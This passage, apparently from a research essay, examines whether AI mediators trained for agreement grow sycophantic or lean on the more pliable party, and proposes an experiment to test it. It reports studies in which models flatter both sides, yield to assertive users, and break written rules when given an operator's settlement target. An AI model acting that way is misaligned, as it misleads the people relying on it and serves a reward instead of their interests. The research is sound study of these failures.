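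Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested something close to this. They took 1,000 personal conflicts from an online forum, gave models two accounts of each conflict, one told by each side, and asked whether the person telling the story was at fault. DeepSeek told both people they were not at fault in 82.3% of conflicts through the programming interface that developers use, compared with 43% in its consumer app. ChatGPT cleared both people more often in the app, by 24 percentage points. An audit through one route may therefore misjudge what people get through the other.

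Telling both sides that they are right would probably make both of them firmer, and would not put more pressure on the contractor. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair it than people who used a less sycophantic one. The difference was 28% in a hypothetical chat and 10% in a live one. The sycophantic AI also mentioned the other person less, yet people trusted it more. Training a model to please each user may therefore work against training it to get agreements.

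In a joint session, the mediator has two people to please. Most research on sycophancy is little help here because sycophancy typically occurs between one user and one system, as *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) points out. There are hints that the homeowner would do better. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models which interpret images often put the user's claims ahead of what the picture shows, especially when the user sounds assertive. According to *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), sycophancy can lead a model judging a debate between other models to echo confident phrasing even when it is wrong. Neither case involved two people negotiating, so although they give reason to test for accommodation, they are not evidence of it.

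### Untrained models and neutral instructions

Many models that people could use as mediators have had no training on mediation outcomes. Hale and Gratch, for example, used general-purpose GPT-5 models, so the calculation about rewards does not apply directly to their mediator. Its instructions were to consider intervening when one party made unreasonable demands that the other could not possibly meet. If it followed them, it would press whichever party overclaimed, whether or not that party was likely to yield. A different and weaker argument is that such a model might still have picked up one-sided habits from what people have written about mediation.

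A second objection is that telling the mediator to be neutral may be enough. Bergen and Kraus reduced flattery to the human level mainly by changing the instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations, which also suggests that some models keep to written rules under pressure. But the other 11 models that Li and colleagues tested broke similar rules. Wording the target more softly did not reliably reduce violations. GPT-5.5 committed them in 25% of runs when the instructions only mentioned a target and 17.5% when they told it to reach one, a difference of three runs. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that some kinds of sycophancy were hard to remove by prompting, though they tested older models.

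Those rules were also clearer than a requirement to be neutral. A model that would never falsify a patient's record might still ask the contractor one more question, because no instruction forbids it. In ProMediAgent, the mediator that Wei and colleagues trained, telling the message-writing model to be neutral would not change what the planner had learned.

### An experiment to settle the question

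Researchers could test the inference by training copies of the same model under different rewards and giving them the same disputes to mediate. Each dispute would run twice, once with a pliable contractor and an assertive homeowner, and once with their temperaments swapped. The bill, the tiles, the opening offers and both reservation points would stay the same, so overclaiming by the contractor could not explain a difference between the two versions.

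The copies would have:

- an agreement reward
- a reward equal to the smaller gain
- no training on mediation

Each copy would run with and without an instruction to be neutral, and with and without an operator's target, such as settling 70% of cases. That makes 12 conditions.

People who did not know the condition would then mark every request for a concession, including questions that imply one, and record which side received it. If the contractor receives 65% of the requests when pliable and 40% when assertive, pliability accounts for 25 percentage points. If the contractor receives 60% both times, the mediator is responding to something else, perhaps the size of the claim. A large gap in the copy rewarded for agreement and small gaps in the other two would strongly support the inference. A similar gap in the untrained copy would suggest that the habit came from another source, such as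 the text the model learned from.

The same transcripts could show whether the mediator gives way to the assertive side. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position under sustained pressure. Researchers could compare how often the mediator drops a proposal after the homeowner gets angry and after a calm objection.

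Researchers could run the disputes in the simulator that Chen and colleagues built, but they would have to add reservation points and check that the party labelled pliable concedes more under the same pressure. The simulations seem fairly realistic. Legal experts who compared 20 of them with human mediations called most aspects a tie, but they preferred the human version on the mediator's awareness of fairness in five disputes and the simulated one in two.

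Researchers would then need to repeat the experiment with people. They could give each person a reservation point and pay them according to their gain over it, with a deduction for accepting a deal worse than no deal. This would show whether the mediator's requests changed the price, how many people it talked into a false agreement, and whether real contractors put up with being pushed. If they walked out more often than simulated ones, a mediator that had learned to press them would lose agreements by doing so.
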